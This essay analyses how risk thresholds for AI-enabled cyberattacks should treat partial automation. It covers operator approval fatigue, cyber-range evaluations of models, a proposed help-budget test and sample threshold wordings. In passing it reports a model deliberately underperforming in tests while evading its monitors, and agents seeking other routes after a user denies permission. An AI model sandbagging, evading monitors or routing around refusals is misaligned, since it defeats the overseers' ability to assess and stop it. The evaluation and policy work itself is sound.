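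The faster an operator approves actions, the higher the daily limit and the less likely the approvals are to stop anything. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of agents makes this bias worse. It draws on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which an operator gets less practice as the machine does more, and so is less prepared when the machine fails. It is a position paper based on other people's research, including early evidence that programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

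#### How often people approve

The most direct evidence comes from Claude Code, which used to ask users for approval by default before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that the users were careless.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command among the requests they are asked to approve. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated reviewer that Anthropic was introducing to replace most manual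 approvals, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in showing that its new feature was better than manual review, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. But neither easily explains the decline during a session, and other research is consistent with it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent failures and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

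B's operator passes the 50-decision mark at the tenth target, during the first day, but may still catch more than 5% of bad plans after that. B's checkpoints come at the end of each stage and take six minutes, so they are more like reviewing a plan than approving a single command, and Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown. A few substantial checkpoints may give the operator more control than hundreds of small ones, so the number of approvals alone is a bad measure of oversight.

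Even an attentive person may not see enough to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie outside the action itself. For example, an operator who approves the use of a password may not know that the agent obtained it from a decoy account set up to catch intruders.

#### What experienced users do instead

People who approve fewer of an AI system's actions may still supervise it closely. In Anthropic's study of autonomy in practice, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this to suggest that oversight changes form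 with experience rather than disappearing.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the figures. The agent still ran uninterrupted in about 91% of experienced users' turns, and the study does not establish whether the interruptions came at the right moments. The recording sheet should therefore include a count of interruptions as well as approvals.

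#### Do these findings apply to criminals?

Criminals have the same limits of memory and attention as anyone else, so an operator will probably read the fiftieth approval request of the day less carefully than the first. Some also use the same tools as everyone else, as GTG-1002 did when it ran Claude Code.

The rate at which testers catch dangerous commands does not carry over to criminals. The testers were supposed to refuse harmful actions, but a criminal wants the harm and will refuse only what might expose them or spoil the attack. A criminal may watch for those dangers more closely than a paid tester, since a mistake could lead to prison. But a mistake that wrecks a victim's system matters much less to the criminal than it would to a programmer who owned the system.

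The available cases suggest that many criminals do not watch their agents closely. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study that found criminals letting agents act autonomously in attack campaigns. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies while agents did the routine work, and who left serious flaws in his own work. But like the exposed servers, these cases over-represent careless operators.

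An assessor should therefore look at the operator's actual behaviour, including response times, instead of using an average taken from programmers. If a request takes two minutes to read and the operator approved it in five seconds, the human involvement in that step was nominal, unless the operator had already read the same information somewhere else.

### The case for keeping the line at full autonomy

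Someone who accepts this arithmetic can still argue that removing the last human changes the kind of danger, and that a threshold should mark that point.

The simplest argument for drawing the line at zero human involvement is that people tire. B's operator can handle 16 targets a day, while A's agents can work through the night on as many as their owner can pay for. For very long lists of targets, the difference is enormous. But the operator's limit depends on how many minutes they spend on each target, and those minutes can fall almost to zero while a person stays involved. Five operators like B's could also reach 80 targets a day without bringing the campaign any closer to full autonomy. The argument therefore supports a limit on output per operator hour, with some attention to total scale, better than it supports a line at zero.

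#### Deterrence and second thoughts

People can also be frightened off, arrested or persuaded to stop. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion piece by Richard Werner, contrasts this with an intrusion into a major AI infrastructure platform that an autonomous system carried out from start to finish. If nobody ordered an attack, the threat of prison cannot prevent it.

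That argument is strong for agents that attack on their own initiative, but a person ordered campaign A, and the police can arrest that person just as they can arrest B's operator. Deterrence before the campaign starts is about the same in both cases.

B's operator has 500 chances to reconsider and stop, while A's has only the moment before giving the instruction. Some of that difference remains even if B's operator barely reads the requests, because a news report about a hospital in chaos could still make them quit halfway through.

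Most of the protection from human reluctance disappears earlier, however, when one person replaces a team. Suppose that each member of a ten-person team independently has a 5% chance of backing out and going to the police. The chance that at least one does so is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single operator. Shrinking the team therefore lowers the chance by about 35 percentage points, and removing the last operator can lower it by only 5 more. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) suggests that this shrinking has already begun. It describes several cases in which lone operators sustained campaigns against multiple victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

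#### Traces

A related argument is that human operators make mistakes that help investigators, as the novice who left gaping holes did. Automated attacks leave evidence too. Otto reports Google's view that tools like exploit_agent give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous forensic traces.

Those traces may reveal the attack without revealing who was behind it. A typed message can give away a language, a time zone or a personal habit, and an operator who types 500 messages gives investigators more to work with than one who types a single instruction. But A's operator still has to obtain access to a model, pay for servers and collect whatever the agents steal. In a weaker form, the argument is still a reason to expect that fewer human steps will make attackers harder to identify, but it does not explain why going from one step to none should matter more than going from 500 to one.

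#### Loss of control

The best argument for special treatment is that an unattended system may continue when nobody can or will stop it. If the police arrest B's operator, each attack stops at its next checkpoint, within about two hours under the assumption above. A's agents continue until they finish their list, run out of money or lose access to the model. The developer can't cut off that access if the model runs on the attackers' own computers.

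This argument holds, but it supports a slightly different threshold, based on whether the campaign would stop if its operator did nothing. Someone who picks the targets on Monday and looks through the stolen data on Friday is involved, but the agents don't need them in between. The same is true if the software treats an unanswered request as approved. A rule aimed at runaway attacks should therefore depend on whether the agents wait for a person, because a rule based only on whether a person took part will miss these cases.

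Refusing a request may not be enough to regain control, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies them permission. This is often useful, but an operator who objects to the aim itself may have to say so explicitly, and an assessor should check that the agents stopped.

#### A clear line

Finally, a rule that applies only when no human takes part is clear, because nobody has to choose a figure. If the threshold were 16 targets per operator per day, people could ask why it isn't 15 or 20, and attackers or developers could dispute the count of hours.

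In a controlled test, a developer can check for full autonomy by giving a model a goal, leaving it alone and seeing whether it succeeds, without having to decide how much human help is too much. That makes full autonomy a sensible thing to test for, but a model that fails the test may still be dangerous with half an hour of human help per target.

The clarity disappears when investigators apply a rule to real attacks. They have to establish that nobody intervened or, under California's wording, that any human involvement was not meaningful, which is at least as debatable as an estimate of hours. A rough estimate can still be useful. Whether B's operator spent 40 hours or 60, one person attacked 100 organisations in less than two weeks.

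## Testing models with and without human help

A campaign record shows what the operator did, but only a test can show what the agents would have managed alone. Most published tests of AI hacking give a model a goal, leave it to work and count its successes, which suits a full-autonomy threshold. They are much less useful for predicting what the model would do for an operator like campaign B's, who can spend half an hour on each target.

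### Why a score without help can mislead

An attack is a chain of steps, so a model can be good at nearly all of them and still score zero. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on a capture-the-flag task, a security puzzle solved by recovering a hidden piece of text. The agent tried to run a program that needed a screen, which its test environment didn't have, and spent its whole budget trying to fix that. On a later attempt, a person stepped in three times, to tell the agent to study the code instead of running it, to supply a file that a firewall had blocked, and to suggest looking at more of the code. The agent did the rest and solved the task.

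Missing software can hold a model back in the same way. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Cheap supporting software then closed the gap. A model could also hide what it can do. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing.

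A score can also overstate how dangerous a model is, because test networks often have nobody defending them. A real security team might respond to the alarms a model sets off by cutting off its access. In December 2025, Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that any defended environment would easily catch the brute-force attacks that long-running models made possible (Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*).

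Models have improved greatly since then, though perhaps less at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the results of tests that the security company Irregular ran with OpenAI. Astra succeeded in 100% of attempts at simulated network attacks and 52% of attempts at evasion tasks, compared with 94% and 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

These errors don't cancel out. An attacker decides how much help the model gets and a defender decides how much resistance it meets, so a test has to vary the two separately.

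### Hints at set stages

The simplest way to test the effect of help is to give every model the same hints. Cybench, a 2024 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, did this with 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions. In the unguided version, a model received only the task, while in the guided version it also received a series of smaller questions leading towards the solution.

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks unguided and 17.5% guided, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15% with guidance. These differences, two tasks and one task, are too small to show whether the hints helped. Both models are long out of date, but the design is still useful because anyone can repeat a test whose hints are fixed in advance. However, fixed hints can't respond to a particular agent's mistake, and the agent without a screen needed someone to notice that it was stuck.

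### People and agents on the same tasks

Tang and colleagues ran a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges. They also ran 12 combinations of agent software and model on the same challenges without human help. The best combination solved 12 of the 17 for about $96 and would have come second. Many of the human players also had an AI assistant, but they often limited its performance by giving it poor prompts and leaving out context.

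Tang and colleagues then asked the best agent's developers to help it with the five tasks it had failed. They solved two more, which raised the total from 71% to 82%, enough to have won the competition. This shows that a little help can matter, but not how much it usually adds. The developers knew their agent well, and Tang and colleagues did not test whether it could have solved the same tasks on a second attempt without help.

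A randomised trial gives a fairer comparison. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. The models' safeguards were on, and half of the people with AI had requests refused.

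The same research team later gave the challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The prompts given to it contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to get around hung processes.

The people in the trial worked like campaign C's team, asking for advice and carrying out the attack themselves. The later test was closer to campaign B. The models had also improved between the two tests, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from letting the agent do the work. Even so, a trial in which people carry out the attack themselves can find almost no uplift from a model that would be dangerous as an agent, because its users limit what it can accomplish.

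Testing the model alone as a third group would help detect this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with a model, novices without one, and the model alone. The model raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices who used it often came close to or exceeded what it achieved alone. If the model had done much better alone, the novices would have been limiting its performance.

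Competition results are weaker evidence than trials because teams choose whether to use AI. In a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams with AI agents solved 27% of challenges and 958 human-only teams solved 16%, but stronger teams may have been more likely to use agents.

### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. A model has to find its own way through each network, usually over many steps. In 2026, the Institute published results from two simulated company networks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

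| | The Last Ones (April) | Zero Energy (December) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted way in | Yes | No |
| Defences | Weak; no active defenders | Hardened, with automated protection but no security team |
| Human help | None | None |
| Successes | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

#### The April test

The Last Ones has 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Counting steps measures partial progress, which a pass-or-fail score would not, but an average doesn't show where the runs stopped. A model that always fails at the same step may need a single hint, while one that fails at a different step each time may need many.

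A success rate of three in ten also understates the danger, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and no defender reacts, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Results also improve with more computing power. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models and finds no point at which the improvement stopped.

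Mythos Preview failed a second range, which simulated an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A person could have tested that skill directly by getting the model past the office systems.

#### The December test

Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive research. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

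The network was in some respects easier to attack than a well-run real one. Nobody watched for intruders or responded to alerts, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says that the Institute regards this as equivalent to starting with a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over such a network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside or stay hidden. The Institute also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test does not show what the public versions would do.

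The Institute nonetheless calls the results a floor for the models' abilities and notes that a human steering the agent could improve the results. On this range, human help can't raise the success rate of a model that already succeeds every time, but it could matter a great deal for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. Sol may have lacked the ability or needed one correction. According to Zorz, the Institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

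### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

In December 2025, OpenAI was preparing for its next models to reach the High level, not Critical. On one set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 had scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra. At that point it had experts' judgement and several days of internal test results, and it was still testing. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, making Astra the first model to receive it.

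Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. The model might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it combined several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI does not state in its announcement how far the experts steered the model, although the exploit clause applies only when there is no human intervention.

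Irregular's results are more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The rating could still be correct, because OpenAI's threshold doesn't require success against the hardest targets. But a verdict can depend heavily on what an assessor means by "hardened". The Institute's later test supports the rating under the goal clause, since the models received only a goal and attacked a hardened network from start to finish.

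### The eleven months before the Critical finding

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement came almost eleven months later, and the confirmed rating followed three and a half weeks after that. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team dates the campaign's disruption to November 2025, and counting from then would shorten the first interval to about nine months. People were steering agents through attacks on real organisations for most of a year before OpenAI found that any model might have reached the level meant for attacks without human involvement.

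The models available in September 2025 were much weaker than Astra. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were among the models that gave people little help in the randomised trial. GTG-1002's software and operators probably mattered more than the model, so testing the model alone would have given poor warning.

The comparison can't prove that the no-human condition caused the delay. The campaign used Claude, while OpenAI's Critical rating applies to its own models. The date of the rating also depends on when OpenAI built and tested Astra, and another company's model may have been able to do the same things earlier. GTG-1002 might not have shown Critical capability even if nobody had taken part, because outside experts described its tools as standard and most of its attacks failed. The start date is uncertain too, since earlier campaigns of this kind may have escaped notice.

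To separate the effect of human help from that of a better model, researchers would need to run the 2025 models on the same tasks with and without help. No such test appears to exist.

### A help-budget test

A help-budget test gives a model the same tasks several times and changes only how often a person may step in. It could work as follows:

1. Choose tasks that the model has not seen and often fails alone. The helper must not know the solutions.
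2. Define one intervention as five minutes in which the helper reads the agent's log and then either sends one short message or takes one action, such as restarting a stuck process. Don't count bare approvals, because they give the agent no new information.
3. Run every task with a budget of 0, 1, 3 and 5 interventions. Start afresh each time, and keep the model version, software, running time and computing budget the same.
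4. Let the helper step in only when the agent asks or has made no progress for a set time.
5. Do some extra runs in which the agent receives a fixed message, such as "try another approach", in place of real help. If these go just as well, the agent needed an interruption and not the helper's knowledge.
6. Plot the share of tasks solved against the number of interventions allowed.

#### Two models with the same score alone

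Suppose that an assessor tests two invented models, X and Y, on 50 tasks.

| Interventions allowed | Solved by X | Solved by Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| 1 | 12 (24%) | 21 (42%) |
| 3 | 14 (28%) | 38 (76%) |
| 5 | 15 (30%) | 41 (82%) |

In a test without people, X and Y look equally dangerous. X's line on the plot is almost flat, which suggests that it lacks abilities that a short message can't supply. Y's line climbs steeply up to three interventions and then levels off, because Y can do most of the work but gets stuck.

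If real targets were like the test tasks, an operator with 100 targets could expect 20 breaches from either model without intervening. Intervening three times per target would take up to 25 hours in total and would add 8 breaches with X or 56 with Y.

Fifty tasks are enough to tell these models apart, but not to measure small effects. When a model solves 10 of 50, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 33%. X's rise from 10 to 14 could therefore be chance, but Y's rise from 10 to 38 is almost certainly too large to be chance.

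The assessor should then repeat the test against active defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues recommend for cyber evaluations in general. Y might lose much of its advantage if defenders shut it out before the helper notices it is stuck.

#### Cost

Four budgets and 50 tasks mean 200 runs per model. These would total about $33,600 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy and about $85,800 at GPT-6 Astra's. Shorter tasks would cost far less. The helpers would spend at most 37.5 hours on interventions. Because a run can last all night, its clock should stop whenever the agent is waiting for help.

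Building the tasks may cost more than running them. Thesis9 reports that the Institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it on their first attempt. A range that a model always solves alone can't show what help adds, so assessors will keep needing harder ranges. Assessors can save money by running the tasks without help first and dropping those the model solves every time.

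#### The helper's skill

An expert can contribute far more in five minutes than a novice can. In Tang and colleagues' competition, skilled players wrote prompts with more technical detail and got better results, while novices often just kept asking for the answer. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the Hack The Box contest, with large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones.

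Assessors should therefore run the test with both novice and expert helpers and plot the results separately. The novice results better indicate how many people could misuse the model, while the expert results better indicate what a capable group could do with it. Because an expert might solve the hard part and send the agent the answer, someone who doesn't know how the run ended should read each of the helper's messages and mark whether it redirected the agent or did the agent's work.

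#### Repeatability

A helper who has seen a task once will give better advice the next time, so each task needs a different helper for each budget. Several people should help at each budget, or the results may reflect one helper's talent.

Results can also depend on the exact version of the model. According to The Decoder, a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version the Institute tested first. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. Assessors should publish the number of runs, the model version and, where it is safe, the helpers' messages, so that others can judge whether the helpers nudged the agent or gave it the answer.

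## Writing thresholds for partial automation

A model can cross a partial-automation threshold even if people still take part in the attack. The threshold can be based on how many stages AI completes, how much human labour it saves, or how much harm follows. OpenAI's High level is partly a threshold of this kind, because it depends on whether a model removes bottlenecks. The sample wordings below are capability triggers, since company safeguards apply to models. A drafter could turn one into a conduct trigger by describing what the model did instead of what it can do.

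### Counting the stages

The simplest draft lists the stages of an attack and says how many AI must be able to complete:

> A model crosses this threshold if it can use tools that an attacker could readily obtain to do the work of the breach stage and at least two of the other three stages of a cyberattack (survey, delivery and affect) against a company with ordinary professional security. A stage counts even if a person starts it, approves it or reviews the result, but not if a person has to supply a step that the model could not.

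Under the last two sentences, human checkpoints alone do not keep a campaign below the threshold. Campaigns A and B both cross it because agents did the work of all four stages. Campaign C does not, because its members carried out the attacks themselves.

The percentage of an attack that a model can carry out depends on how the drafter divides the attack into stages. Google DeepMind's researchers use seven stages, which split the breach and what follows it more finely than the UK's four. A model that can do everything up to gaining access completes three of the UK's four stages (75%) but only four of Google DeepMind's seven (57%). The rule should therefore name its stages rather than give a percentage of "the attack".

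Stages also differ in how much work they take. Suppose a skilled person without AI needs 100 hours per target: 20 for survey, 10 for delivery, 50 for breach and 20 for affect. A model that does only the breach saves 50 hours, as much as a model that does the other three stages. The sample wording requires the breach stage for this reason, but it still misses a model that does only the breach.

Some abilities don't belong to any one stage. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tested an early Gemini model on 50 challenges. The model succeeded at 40% of those about staying hidden and about 6% of those about exploiting flaws. It is long out of date, but a count based on the UK's four stages would have left out staying hidden, which it did best.

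Testers also have to decide whether the model must complete the stages in one run. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested a single task, but none of the 13 that simulated a complete attack. For this draft, testers should start each stage as if the previous one had succeeded, since an operator like B's can sometimes get an attack past a point where the model fails.

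### Measuring the fall in labour or cost

A drafter can avoid arguments about stages by measuring the human work that is left.

#### Google DeepMind's tenfold threshold

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) had two cyber thresholds of this kind. A model crossed one if attackers could use it to "drastically reduce the cost (e.g. through full automation)" of end-to-end attacks on poorly defended organisations. It crossed the other if it helped enough with high-impact attacks to cut the overall cost or resources needed by "an order of magnitude or more" compared with the AI technology and tools of 2024.

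Full automation was only an example of how costs might fall, so a model could have crossed either threshold even if it needed an operator's approval. If campaign C shows what a team could do with 2024 tools, campaign B takes 1/80 as many human hours.

Other companies have used similar figures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs for tasks such as finding unknown flaws. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

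#### Why Google DeepMind replaced it

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* replaced both cost thresholds with a single test of "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.1 kept this test in April 2026.

The public explanation was short. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the company sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The Gemini 3 Pro report adds that the new method assesses expected real-world harm more directly, whereas the old one focused mainly on capability in isolation.

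Neither explanation is that cost was too hard to measure. Cost is no longer part of the threshold, but Google DeepMind still estimates it as evidence when applying the threshold. To interpret Gemini 3 Pro's results, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. It asked one or two experts on each attack to estimate what every phase had cost and how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate.

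The change makes sense because a tenfold fall in the cost of a trivial attack may do little harm. But the company also removed its only number. Outsiders can argue about whether a saving is tenfold, whereas the new text gives no figure for "sufficient" uplift or "severe" harm. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, notes that the company also updated its test benchmark before releasing Gemini 3 Pro. Because both the definition and the test changed, verdicts from before and after are hard to compare.

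#### A labour draft

The following wording keeps the number but limits it to attacks that matter:

> A model crosses this threshold if it lets a person with ordinary professional skill complete the reference attacks in at most one-tenth of the human hours per successful attack that the person would need with tools publicly available at the end of 2021. It also crosses the threshold if it lets that person complete reference attacks that they could not complete with those tools. Human hours include planning, approvals, corrections and checking. Assessors spread setup time over 100 targets.

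The reference attacks are a fixed set that assessors run on test networks. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest choosing them to represent the attacks that organisations face, much as the basket of goods used to measure inflation represents what people buy. For their own set, they analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack, including phishing and attacks on unknown flaws.

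If a person without AI needs 100 hours per target, A cuts the labour 10,000-fold, B 200-fold and C 2.5-fold. A and B easily cross the threshold. C would cross it only if its team needed at least 400 hours per target without AI.

Adding checkpoints barely helps an operator stay below this line. B's operator would have to make 100 six-minute decisions per target, instead of five, to reduce the saving to tenfold.

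Setup time can make a bigger difference. If B's operator also spent 50 hours building the system, the saving would be 100-fold for 100 targets but only about twofold for a single target, so the rule has to specify the number of targets.

The draft counts successful attacks because agents may fail more often than people. If B's agents succeeded against one target in ten and a skilled person against one in two, B would take 5 hours per breach and the person 200. The saving would then be 40-fold instead of 200-fold.

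Measuring the saving in hours can give a different result from measuring it in money. At $100 an hour, B's operator costs $50 per target. If the agents' computing costs $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on the UK's hardened test network, the total is $218, a 46-fold saving on the $10,000 for a person working alone. Money is the better measure of whether an attack is worth attempting, but it changes with wages and computing prices. Hours show more directly how many targets one operator can attack, so they suit a rule aimed at campaigns like B.

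### Measuring the result

A third way is to base the threshold on the effects of automation, regardless of how humans and AI divide the work. Anthropic does this for AI research, where full automation and rapid progress are both dangerous and either could happen without the other.

#### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has a threshold for automated research that a model can cross in either of two ways:

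- Substitution: Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- Acceleration: AI progress speeds up dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with the automation of AI research.

The acceleration limb is met only if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities. The baselines are the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

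Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which makes a ninefold improvement. Two such years make an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so a doubled rate means improving 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. Doubling the rate is also different from doubling each researcher's productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

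The substitution criterion resembles a full-autonomy threshold because it requires models to replace the whole research staff. If Anthropic still needed people to choose the experiments, its models would not meet this criterion, even if they did everything else. The acceleration criterion could still be met, because it requires a certain speed of progress and a plausible cause but does not limit how many people remain. Having a researcher approve every experiment would not change this unless the approvals slowed progress.

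Google DeepMind also has separate thresholds for automating AI research and for accelerating it. The Gemini 3 Pro report explains that the two abilities would probably appear together, but that either alone could raise some of the risks. In February 2025, the acceleration threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress substantially, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Since version 3.0, it has covered only a model that "has been used" in this way, and it no longer includes the example. Taken literally, the new wording means that a model reaches the threshold only after the acceleration has happened. Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", also covers acceleration that the company expects but has not yet seen.

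Anthropic's threshold also has a gap. The company revised it in July, partly to clarify that steady or slowing overall progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Its reason was that other factors might keep cancelling out the gains from AI. This makes sense for a rule meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize", but it would make less sense for cyberattacks. If AI made attackers far more productive while better defences kept total losses flat, the victims of the additional attacks would still be worse off.

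#### A result draft for cyberattacks

A cyber version should therefore compare losses with what they would have been without the model, and not with last year's:

> A model crosses this threshold if (1) it can complete the reference attacks without human help, or (2) the developer observes or expects that the model, without safeguards, would add at least $500 million a year to losses from cyberattacks, and it is plausible that a substantial part of this increase comes from AI doing work that people would otherwise have done. Condition (2) can be met regardless of how much humans are involved in the attacks.

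A crosses under condition (1). B does not show that the model meets condition (1), so it depends on condition (2), as does C.

All three campaigns did equal damage, so damage alone cannot show how much AI contributed. One way to estimate AI's contribution is to subtract the number of targets the same people could have attacked in the same time without it. If each target takes 100 hours without AI, C's team could have used its 4,000 hours to attack 40 of its 100 targets, so AI added 60. B's operator could have attacked half a target in 50 hours, so AI added 99.5. At an average loss of $1 million per target, crossing the threshold would take six campaigns a year like B, which would add $597 million, or nine like C.

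| Draft | Campaign A | Campaign B | Campaign C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stages | Crossed: four of four | Crossed: four of four | Not shown: none |
| Labour | Crossed: 10,000-fold saving | Crossed: 200-fold saving | Not shown: 2.5-fold saving |
| Result | Crossed: no human help needed | Crossed at six such campaigns a year | Crossed at nine such campaigns a year |

Only the result draft can cover C. Advice that makes many teams two or three times as productive can do as much damage as agents that make a few people 200 times as productive.

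### Estimating harm before it happens

A developer who uses the result draft before releasing a model has to estimate how much harm the model would add. Several research groups have proposed doing this by breaking the harm into factors.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with attackers who use little or no AI. It estimates how often they attack, how likely each tactic is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then judge how these figures would change for a model with given benchmark scores. They give ranges to reflect their uncertainty, and a computer samples many combinations of values from those ranges to show how widely the total risk could vary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar approach to cyberattacks and separates AI's effects on the effectiveness, number and targets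 of attacks. This separation is useful for partial automation because an operator's approvals mainly limit the number of attacks.

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks to set and monitor cyber thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, such as a model's skill or the number of phishing attacks, with arrows showing which ones influence others. Each quantity has a set of possible states, and the probability of each state depends on the quantities whose arrows point to it. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result, the network updates all the connected probabilities.

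They argue that most company thresholds treat a model as dangerous on one side of a line and safe on the other, although the evidence is nearly always uncertain. Many thresholds also use words such as "meaningful" without defining them, or don't say whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A network can represent the attacker's skill and the model's autonomy as separate quantities, so that human involvement changes the estimate by degrees instead of deciding the whole verdict.

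Jackson and colleagues use phishing to illustrate the method and do not propose a definitive threshold. One study they cite found that 54% of people clicked on links in highly automated, personalised phishing messages. Human experts did about as well, while only 12% of people clicked on links in ordinary phishing messages. In a network, a result like this would raise the estimated success rate of each message, while evidence about automation would raise the estimated number of messages.

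#### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. It estimates the harm from a model that would let people run campaigns like B.

1. Estimate the harm without AI. Suppose that 200 attackers each work 1,000 hours a year. At 100 hours per target, they attack 2,000 targets in total. If 10% of the attacks succeed and each breach costs $1 million, the yearly loss is $200 million.
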